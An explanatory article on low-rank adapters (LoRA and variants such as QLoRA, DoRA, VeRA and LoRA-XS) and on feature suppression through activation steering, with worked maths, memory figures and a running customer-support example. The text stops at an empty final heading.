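# Low-rank adapters and feature suppression: changing a language model's behaviour without full retraining

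## What does it mean to tune a model without retraining it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and developers have traditionally changed that behaviour by training the weights further. Two families of methods avoid most of that work. A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation") is a small trained add-on to the weights, while the original weights stay fixed. In feature suppression, a developer finds the direction in the model's internal state that represents a concept or habit, and weakens it. Engineers developed adapters to customise very large models with fewer resources. Suppression comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, where researchers first intervened on a model's internals to understand it.

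Suppose a software company wants a support assistant that answers customers briefly and only in English. The general chat model it starts with writes four paragraphs when two sentences would do, and replies in French to customers who write in French.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The model splits a customer's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that turns an input vector into an output vector, where each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. After training, the weights are the same for every customer. An activation is the vector that the model computes at some layer while it processes a particular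 piece of text, so "My invoice is wrong" and its French translation produce different activations even though the model applies the same weights to both.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share one running activation vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. As *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets out, a layer writes to the stream twice: first from its attention module, which carries information from one token to another, and then from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the sum, leaving out some rescaling, as

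hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream once the attention module has added its part. Unrolled over all layers, the formula makes the stream at any depth equal to the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. By the time the model picks the first word of its reply, the stream presumably carries some trace of the language the customer used and of how long an answer the situation calls for. Because the stream is a sum, a developer can change it by altering a matrix that writes to it, or by adding and subtracting vectors directly.

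### Post-training and full fine-tuning

After its first large training run on general text, a model tends to continue the text it is given and often doesn't treat a question as something to answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

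Post-training covers all training and adjustment after that first run. Lambert divides the training part into instruction tuning, which teaches the model the format of questions and answers from examples; preference tuning, which uses judgements about which of several answers is better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The support company's chat model has already had this training. The company wants one more adjustment, and "original model" will mean the chat model before that adjustment.

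The direct method is full fine-tuning, further training in which every weight may change. The company collects a few thousand customer questions and writes a short English answer to each. For each example, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the wanted answer. It then computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each weight on those probabilities. An optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, adjusts all the weights slightly to make the wanted answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adapters, represents the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the original weights plus a change that contains as many numbers as the original.

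That means the method needs a lot of resources, starting with memory during training. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list what a computer must store for each weight when training with Adam, a widely used optimiser that keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. For a model with 8 billion weights, their figures work out as follows.

| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | 8-billion-weight model |
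|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| High-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

A model whose weights take up 16 GB needs 128 GB of memory to train, not counting activations, which is more than one 80 GB graphics processor can hold. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a lower minimum of 12 bytes per weight, because it leaves out the high-precision copy of the weights. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights needs 840 GB. The total also depends on the optimiser, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) reviews several that store less than Adam does.

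Activations also take up memory. Their share grows with the length of the texts and the number of examples processed at once, and *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) notes that with large batches they can fill nearly all the memory. The memory needed for gradients and optimiser values depends only on how many weights are being trained, so freezing most of the weights removes most of it but reduces the memory used by activations much less.

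A few thousand support answers do not take long to train on, and *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning as limited by memory more often than by computation. The paper recommends full fine-tuning with small batches and Adafactor, an optimiser that uses less memory. This takes about as much memory as training an adapter, so full fine-tuning is possible with limited memory, at least for models whose weights fit in it.

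A cheaper optimiser does nothing about storage afterwards. Every fully fine-tuned variant is a complete copy of the model. If the support company also wants an assistant for its sales staff and another for its German customers, it has to store and run three models. Hu and colleagues worked this out for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes 350 GB, so a hundred variants take about 35 TB. A hundred small adapters beside a single shared copy take about 354 GB. In training, the adapters brought memory use down from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. (The 1.2 TB comes to about 7 bytes per weight, well under the 16 in the table, so their set-up must have stored less for each one.)

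### Prompt, weights and activations

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups methods for adapting a trained model by whether they modify the input, the weights or the activations.

The input is the easiest part to change. The company can put "Answer in at most two sentences, and only in English" at the start of every conversation. Adding this instruction requires no training, and an employee can rewrite it in a minute. But models are sensitive to a prompt's wording and to the order of any examples in it, and the instruction takes up space in the context window that the conversation could use.

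At the level of the weights, the company can choose full fine-tuning or a low-rank adapter. The adapter consists of two small trained matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA. Since W never changes, one server can keep a single copy of the original model in memory alongside many adapters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, lists this among the practical reasons for choosing adapters.

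Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, either to strengthen what the direction represents or to weaken it. Feature suppression is steering that weakens it. If the company can find a direction that represents writing in French, it can weaken that direction at every step of every reply. Steering leaves the model itself unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the intervention stops. An adapter is just as easy to remove as long as it is kept separate from the model, but undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the original model.

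These places overlap more than the list suggests. A prompt can only work by changing the activations that follow it, and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses this to describe prompting as a form of steering. The paper finds that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely changes those of others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. Suppression can also be moved from the activations into the weights, and the concept of rank makes it easy to see how.

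### Rank, and suppression written into the weights

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3) turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + 6x₂, x₁ + 3x₂), which equals (x₁ + 3x₂) times (2, 1). Every output lies on the same line, so the matrix has rank one, and the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 3) describe it completely. The row determines which input pattern the matrix responds to, and the column determines the direction of its output. A rank-one change added to one of the assistant's weight matrices could respond to signs that an answer is dragging on, and its only output would be a push towards ending the answer.

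Describing a matrix by a row and a column saves no numbers when the matrix is 2 × 2, but the saving grows quickly with size. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts weight changes, adapters and steering vectors into one formula and counts the numbers each requires. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 entries, so an unrestricted change to a square weight matrix of that width takes about 151 million numbers, while a rank-four adapter takes 98,304 and a steering vector takes 12,288. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, and on some of their GPT-3 tasks a rank of one or two was enough.

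Now let d be a vector of length one that stands for French, and W a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For an input z, the matrix adds Wz to the stream. The part of this that lies along d is d(dᵀWz), where dᵀWz is a single number, the strength of French in what the matrix writes. Subtracting that part gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

and the right-hand side is again an ordinary matrix multiplication. The company can compute W − ddᵀW once, do the same for every matrix that writes to the stream, and ship the result as a normal model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give this derivation and point out that the edited model runs at no extra cost. The subtracted piece, ddᵀW, has rank one. A suppression written into the weights thus has the same form as a rank-one adapter, except that it comes from a formula and not from training. It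 is also the same for every input, a limitation that *WAQS* (2026) sets out to lift.

The same algebra with a plus sign strengthens a direction, and Glass and colleagues used it for something close to what the support company wanted. They estimated a direction for brevity by comparing activations on requests for short and long answers, then amplified it in the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On 300 questions that invite long explanations, the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Each question already included an instruction to answer very briefly, so the edit shortened answers more than the prompt alone did. Amplifying at full strength in every layer produced degenerate text, so the researchers had to tune the strength layer by layer.

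Some steering methods add the same vector to the activations whatever the input. Glass and colleagues conclude that no weight edit can absorb this offset, which is right for the weight matrices themselves. However, *Why Steering Works* treats the offset as a change to a layer's bias, a constant vector that some layers add after multiplying by the weights, and a developer who is free to add a bias can store the offset there.

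### Features as directions

All of this assumes that "French" or "brevity" corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. In work on suppression, a direction that stands for a concept, a topic or a habit is called a feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once. Inputs about cats end up near each other because they all score high on features such as furriness and pointy ears. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), traces its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but the idea is older. In 2013 researchers noticed that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus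 "woman", as if a single step along one line changed the gender of a word.

There is considerable evidence that language models represent concepts as directions. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and political leaning, and have changed models' output by pushing activations along them. Lee and colleagues' table of cases includes the step from English to French in Llama 2 7B, which is encouraging for the support company. The table also includes clear counterexamples. Several language models represent the days of the week as a circle and the numbers in an addition problem as a spiral. In two models, relations that often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, were linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, were not.

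These failures rule out the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls that version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version holds only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no finding could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a feature that doesn't fit was not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data. One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the choice of feature. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear readout of whether a stone was black or white was only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but a linear readout of whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent was 99 per cent accurate.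 *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

This dispute matters less for changing a model's behaviour than it might seem. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only approximate linearity at the point of intervention, and Barez and colleagues settle on "useful approximation". That seems the right working attitude, but Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction which reliably shifts a behaviour may be only one of several ways the model represents it. The support company could therefore remove a direction for French and still get the occasional French reply.

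Researchers also use "feature suppression" to name an unrelated defect in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Standard training penalises large feature strengths, so the network's estimates of them are too low. In the simplest case, where the true strength is 1 and the penalty is c per unit of strength, the estimate a minimises (a − 1)² + ca, which gives a = 1 − c/2. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect. It is a measurement error and doesn't change the language model's behaviour. From here on, "feature suppression" means only deliberately weakening or removing a feature to change what a model does.

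## How does a low-rank adapter change a model?

Two years before LoRA, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new layers into BERT, a Google language model, and trained them while leaving nearly all of the original weights unchanged. They added two to each transformer layer, one after the attention module and one after the MLP. Each inserted layer shrinks a vector from d numbers to a much smaller m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. Engineers call it a bottleneck adapter because of its narrow middle. Each adapter has 2md + d + m trained numbers, and in practice the adapters together came to between 0.5 and 8 per cent of the original model's size.

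Houlsby and colleagues started the adapters' weights close to zero, so BERT at first behaved almost as before. When the weights started much further from zero, training sometimes failed. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, BERT averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. Storing BERT and the adapters for all nine test sets took 1.3 times the space of BERT alone, whereas full fine-tuning required nine complete copies.

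Bottleneck adapters slowed the model down because they sit in line with the other layers, so the processor can't start on an adapter until the layer before it has finished. Hu and colleagues timed this on GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model. The adapters added only 2 or 3 per cent to the running time with 32 long texts at once, but 21 to 30 per cent with one short text. Replying to a customer in a chat is much closer to the second case.

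Meanwhile Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning really needs. They froze the original weights θ₀ and computed the new ones as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where z is a short list of trained numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. They then looked for the shortest z that reached 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones, and the requirement also fell as a model's first training run went on. The researchers concluded that this first run teaches a model so much about language in general that a new task takes very little to specify.

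Ninety per cent is a lenient threshold, since a model that would have scored 85 with full fine-tuning meets it with 76.5. Training only a few numbers also doesn't imply a low-rank change, because a random projection can spread 207 numbers so that every weight matrix changes in all directions at once. Hu and colleagues added the low-rank hypothesis themselves, inspired by the finding.

### The formula

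Full fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, and ΔW can be any matrix of the same size. LoRA allows only a ΔW of rank r or less. Every such matrix equals a product BA, where A has r rows and as many columns as the layer has inputs, and B has as many rows as the layer has outputs and r columns. With a scaling factor in front, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Only A and B change in training. The developer picks the rank r and the constant α beforehand. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that the product form also means the training program doesn't have to enforce the limit on rank. BA can't exceed rank r whatever numbers A and B contain, so ordinary optimisers work unchanged.

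A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a weight matrix W with 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so together they have 65,536 trained entries, or 0.39 per cent as many as W. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, this share is 2r/d, so the same rank requires training a smaller share in a wider model. At rank 2,048, A and B together have as many entries as W, so the adapter no longer reduces the number of entries to train.

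In a rank-one adapter for a layer with three inputs and three outputs, B could be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.5, 0, −0.5), with α/r set to 1. For an input x, Ax is a single number, and the adapter adds that number times B to the original matrix's output.

| Input x | Ax | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0, −1) |
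| (3, 7, 1) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | (1, 0, 2) |

The row A measures how far the first entry exceeds the third and ignores the middle one. The column B sets the direction of the result. So the adapter reads one direction and writes another, and it has no effect on an input with no component along the direction it reads. If the support company's adapter read "this customer is writing in French" and wrote "answer in English", customers who write in English would see no difference. A steering vector that adds the same offset to every activation has no such condition.

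A rank-eight adapter has eight of these pairs. Thinking Machines writes the product as a sum of rank-one pieces, BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + … + b₈a₈ᵀ, where each aᵢ is a row of A and each bᵢ is a column of B. Training does not force each pair to correspond to one concept. A developer can mix the columns of B and adjust the rows of A to compensate, and the product stays the same.

Hu and colleagues found that a trained rank-four adapter in GPT-3 amplified directions that were present but faint in the original weights. They took a query matrix W, one of the matrices in the attention module, and measured its strength along the adapter's directions. It was 0.32, compared with 0.02 along four random directions and 21.67 along the four strongest directions of W itself. The adapter's own strength was 6.91, so it boosted those faint directions by a factor of about 20. At rank 64 the factor was only about 2. In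 a separate comparison of a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter, only the strongest direction overlapped much between the two, and Hu and colleagues suspect that most of the rest was noise picked up in training.

On this evidence, an adapter mostly amplifies something the original model could already compute but made little use of. That would fit a task such as answering briefly, which the chat model can already do. But a few matrices in one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

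### Why B starts at zero, and what α/r does

Before training, the program fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model begins as an exact copy of the original.

If A and B both started at zero, the adapter would still leave the model unchanged at first, but it could never train. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix W′. By the chain rule, the gradient is (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A. Both are zero when A and B are zero, so the optimiser would never update either matrix. With a random A and a zero B, the first step changes only B. B is then nonzero, so A also changes from the second step on. Random values in both matrices would also allow training, but they would add noise to every adapted layer before the first step.

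The factor α/r keeps adapters of different rank comparable. Thinking Machines explains this by treating the adapter as a sum of r rank-one pieces, each of which changes by the same average amount at the first update, whatever the rank. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Without the division, a rank-64 adapter would shift the model about eight times as far as a rank-8 adapter at the same learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. In the company's experiments, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

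A common setting is α = 32, which gives a scaling factor of 4 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 64. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it, because with the Adam optimiser changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

### One training step

Suppose the example pairs a question about an invoice with a two-sentence answer in English. The program runs the text through the model. At each adapted matrix, the layer multiplies its input x by the frozen matrix W to get Wx. Separately, A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B expands those eight back to 4,096. The layer scales this second result by α/r and adds it to Wx. The program doesn't need to build the full-size matrix BA, because applying A and then B takes 65,536 multiplications per token, while applying BA would take almost 17 million.

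The program then works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, as in full fine-tuning. It has to pass through the frozen matrices too, because an adapter in an early layer affects the answer only through the layers above it. But it computes weight gradients only for A and B, and the optimiser updates them and leaves W unchanged.

Training a rank-8 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, takes about 16.4 GB of memory, 87 per cent less than the 128 GB for full fine-tuning, not counting activations in either case. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-256 adapter on the same matrices has 0.70 billion trained numbers. The count is proportional to the rank, so a rank-8 adapter has about 22 million, or 0.27 per cent of the number in the model. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per trained weight, which comes to 0.35 GB. Memory falls by less than the 99.7 per cent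 cut in trained numbers because the frozen weights still take up 16 GB.

Activations reduce the total saving further, because the gradient for A depends on the layer's input, which the program must either keep from the forward pass or compute again. For these reasons, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns against expecting 99 per cent fewer trained numbers to mean 99 per cent less memory or time.

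The saving in time is smaller still. In full fine-tuning, each weight matrix takes part in three multiplications of about equal size per step: one for the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back to the layer's input, and one to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. An adapter removes only the last, which would save at best a third of the time. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3, speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, so each token took about a quarter less time.

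### Keeping the adapter separate or merging it

Training produces a small file containing the matrices A and B. For an 8-billion-weight model with a rank-8 adapter on every matrix, the file is about 44 MB.

If the company keeps the adapter separate, the server computes Wx and (α/r)BAx for every token and adds them, as in training. At this rank, the adapter adds well under one per cent to the arithmetic. It can add a larger percentage to the running time, because the processor has to start two additional small operations for each adapted matrix. With separate adapters, the company can still remove or swap them freely, and its support and sales assistants can share one server.

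The company can instead merge the adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once for each matrix and storing the result in place of W. The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the merged model runs at the same speed as the original. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way, because no single matrix can reproduce the nonlinear function in its middle.

In principle, a merge can be undone, and Hu and colleagues describe switching tasks by subtracting BA and adding another adapter's B′A′. In practice, subtracting BA may not restore W exactly, because 16-bit weights hold only about two or three significant digits and each addition rounds the result. It is safer to merge into a copy, as Raschka describes, and keep the original, but each variant then takes another 16 GB, which gives up the saving in storage. A merged model also applies the same adapter to every request, so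 a server can't mix support and sales questions in one batch.

Merging the adapter into the model makes sense for a single assistant that runs all day. The support company is considering three variants, so it would be better off keeping the adapters separate, at least until it settles on final versions.

### QLoRA and the memory of the frozen model

The frozen weights take up most of the memory, so *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in less space by quantising them, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. It uses 4 bits per weight instead of 16, and 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values.

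A model stored this coarsely is difficult to train directly, because a typical update is much smaller than the gap between two neighbouring values and rounding would erase it. QLoRA avoids this problem by freezing the original weights in 4 bits and training a 16-bit adapter beside them.

The method divides the weights into blocks of 64. In each block it finds the largest absolute value, divides all the weights by it so that they lie between −1 and 1, and rounds each to the nearest allowed value. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.10, a weight of −0.05 becomes −0.5 before rounding. The computer stores each rounded weight as a 4-bit code, and stores the divisor, 0.10, with the block. Small blocks limit how many weights a single unusually large one can affect. If the whole matrix shared one divisor, that weight would cause all the others to be rounded to a few values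 near zero.

Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the 16 values closer together near zero, where most of the weights are. They call this format 4-bit NormalFloat.

The divisors also take up space, since a 32-bit divisor for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Quantising the divisors too, which the paper calls double quantisation, reduces this to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion weights. Finally, a paged optimiser moves the optimiser's values into the computer's ordinary memory when a long text would otherwise overflow the graphics processor's memory.

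Each time the model uses a matrix, the program converts the matrix's 4-bit codes back to 16-bit numbers, multiplies the input by the converted matrix, and passes gradients through it to the adapter. With this method, Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. For a 7-billion-weight model, the 4-bit weights took up 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB.

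QLoRA reports no loss of quality compared with full fine-tuning in 16 bits. The researchers could check this directly only on smaller models, because they lacked the computing resources for full fine-tuning at 33 or 65 billion weights. Merging is also harder, because the sum of a 4-bit weight and a 16-bit change rarely equals one of the 16 allowed values. A developer must either store the merged model in 16 bits or round the weights again, which introduces new error.

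### DoRA: size and direction trained apart

Each column of a weight matrix is a vector with a length and a direction. For example, the column (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). *DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how full fine-tuning and LoRA change length and direction in the query and value matrices of VL-BART, a model that handles images and text. Under LoRA, matrices whose columns turned further also changed more in length. Under full fine-tuning the correlation was slightly negative, so columns could turn a lot while their lengths barely changed.

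DoRA gives the lengths trained numbers of their own:

W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

The division scales every column of W + BA to length one, and m holds one trained length per column. Before training, m contains the original lengths and BA is zero, so W′ equals W. To stretch (3, 4) without turning it, training only has to raise its entry in m from 5 to, say, 6. For a 4,096-wide matrix, m adds only 4,096 numbers, but it lets the adapter stretch every column by a different amount. This is generally a full-rank change, which no rank-eight BA can produce. DoRA's total change to a matrix is therefore no longer low-rank, although the developer can still merge it.

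On a set of commonsense reasoning tests, Liu and colleagues measured average scores of 80.8 for LoRA and 85.2 for DoRA with Meta's LLaMA 3 8B at rank 32. DoRA still averaged 85.0 at half that rank. On the older LLaMA 13B, the gain was one point. These gains are better supported than their explanation, which rests on the pattern in VL-BART and the conjecture that this pattern reflects how well each method learns. DoRA has no shortfall to correct on tasks where a well-configured LoRA already matches full fine-tuning.

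DoRA can also use much more memory than LoRA, even though it trains only slightly more parameters. *CrossVLA* (2026) compares the two on a robot-control model with 7 billion weights. DoRA increased the number of trained parameters from 33.55 to 34.08 million, but peak memory rose from 17.93 to 26.17 GB because that implementation builds the whole adapted matrix in every layer on each pass.

### VeRA and LoRA-XS: fewer numbers per adapter

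An adapter is small compared with the model, but a provider that wants one for every user has to store many of them. For GPT-3, a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices takes 144 MB at 16 bits per number, so a million adapters take 144 TB.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, stopped training A and B altogether. Both matrices contain random numbers that never change, and all layers share the same pair. For each layer, training adjusts only two vectors, d and b. The adapter multiplies the r numbers in Ax by the entries of d, applies B, and multiplies the outputs by the entries of b:

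h = Wx + b ⊙ B(d ⊙ Ax)

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The vector b starts at zero, for the same reason that B does in LoRA. A computer can regenerate the random matrices from the seed of its random number generator, so the saved file contains just the vectors and the seed. For a 4,096-wide matrix at rank 8 that means 4,104 numbers. An increase in rank adds one number per matrix, where in LoRA it adds 8,192, and Kopiczko and colleagues could afford ranks as high as 1,024.

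In the VeRA paper's tests on Llama 7B, VeRA trained 1.6 million parameters, compared with 159.9 million for a rank-64 LoRA, and GPT-4 scored its answers nearly as high. On the GLUE benchmark, both methods scored 87.8 with RoBERTa-Large. With the smaller RoBERTa-Base, VeRA scored 85.2 and LoRA 86.6.

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, also froze A and B, but derived them from the original weights using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by strength. They kept the r strongest pieces, placed a small r × r matrix R between A and B, and trained only R. At rank 16, R has 256 entries, however wide the model is, and the million GPT-3 adapters shrink from 144 TB to 96 GB. They report that LoRA-XS matched or outperformed LoRA on several benchmarks of language understanding, mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

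A LoRA-XS adapter can only recombine the directions in which the original matrix is strongest. This restriction is in tension with the measurement on GPT-3, where an unrestricted adapter used faint directions and largely left the strong ones unused. Bałazy and colleagues justify the restriction by assuming that gradients in fine-tuning resemble those from the model's initial training. Their tests partly fit this assumption, since directions taken from the weights worked clearly better than random ones on several language tasks but made little difference in classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

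Neither method saves much memory during training. In the QLoRA example, the adapter took up 26 MB and the frozen weights 5 GB, so making the adapter a hundred times smaller would free half a per cent of their combined memory. The benefit is that smaller adapters are easier to store and move. A later method, TinyLoRA, makes them even smaller.

For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the methods compare as follows.

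| Method | Trained numbers | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | – |
| LoRA | 65,536 | Cost of training and storing a full copy |
| QLoRA | 65,536 | Memory taken up by the frozen weights |
| DoRA | 69,632 | Length and direction changing together |
| VeRA | 4,104 | Storage for very many adapters |
| LoRA-XS | 64 | Storage for very many adapters |

### Which variants people use in 2026

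Li and colleagues call LoRA the "de facto standard" for adapting large models efficiently and count dozens of variants. Most of these variants rarely appear outside the papers that proposed them. QLoRA is the clear exception, and researchers in other fields now use it routinely. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses it to train a model that describes what a protein does, and *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) compares it with other methods for answering questions in Portuguese.

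DoRA is established but less common. Developers can turn it on with one setting in PEFT, a widely used software library from the AI company Hugging Face. New work still builds on DoRA, including *ChainDoRA* (2026), which keeps the separate lengths and replaces the two low-rank matrices with a chain of smaller factors. PEFT also supports VeRA, which Hugging Face's *VeRA* page recommends when the number of trained values must be very small. Library support makes a method easy to try, but it is weak evidence that many people use it. LoRA-XS seems to remain mainly a research method.

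The support company has three assistants and a few thousand examples for each, so it doesn't need adapters as small as 64 numbers per matrix. Plain LoRA would work well, or QLoRA if the original model doesn't fit on the company's graphics card.

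## How much can a low-rank adapter learn, and what does the model forget?

The support company's rank-8 adapter would have 0.27 per cent as many trained numbers as the model. In experiments published in September 2025, Thinking Machines tested whether such a small addition can learn as much as full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models both ways, with adapters of rank 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. For supervised training it used Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with answers, and OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning. It compared the methods by their loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the desired answers, where p is the probability the model gives to each token.

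With high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, loss fell along nearly the same straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed that line at first and then fell behind it, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling after that, but more slowly. The researchers interpret this slowdown as the adapter running out of capacity. Until then, an adapter needs no more examples than full fine-tuning to reach the same loss.

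### Learning rate, batch size and choice of layers

The match depends on a few settings, most of all the learning rate. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter was 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the factor was closer to 15. B starts at zero, so changes to A have little effect until B has grown, and a higher rate makes up for this slow start. The support company's run would be short, since one pass over its 3,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 94 steps. Nobody has explained why the factor is about ten. Thinking Machines' own derivation predicts a factor equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32.

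A poorly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look less capable than it is. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They began with conventional learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a rank-16 adapter. Over 15 runs each, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63 per cent and LoRA 82.57 per cent. They then tried six rates for each method on a separate set of prompts. The best rate for each method was a quarter of the conventional one, so LoRA's was still ten times higher. But the conventional rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points from its best, and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2 points. With the new rates, LoRA reached 84.45 per cent and full fine-tuning 84.07 per cent, which is equivalent within the margin the researchers had set in advance.

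Multiplying a workable learning rate for full fine-tuning by ten can therefore still give a bad rate for the adapter. This sensitivity may depend on the kind of training, because adapters tolerated a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did in Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning runs.

Alderete and colleagues did not repeat the learning-rate search on a matching decoder, a model that generates text, where full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about 2.7 points at the conventional rates. The gap closed when they trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. LoRA gained 4.0 points and reached 82.7 per cent, against 82.6 for full fine-tuning. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. The support company should therefore try several learning rates, and perhaps richer examples, before deciding that an adapter is too small.

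On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, Thinking Machines found that large batches raised the loss more for adapters than for full fine-tuning. A higher rank did not reduce this difference, so the likely cause is that training the product BA works differently from training W directly. The difference matters less in practice because both methods did best with small batches.

How much an adapter learns depends a good deal on which layers it is applied to. Hu and colleagues put their adapters only on the attention matrices, and many developers copied them. In Thinking Machines' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone, with 0.25 billion trained parameters, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLPs alone, with 0.24 billion. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the MLPs brought no further improvement. The researchers suggest that the layers with the most weights dominate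 the early stages of fine-tuning, and most of a model's weights are in its MLPs.

### How much information training contains

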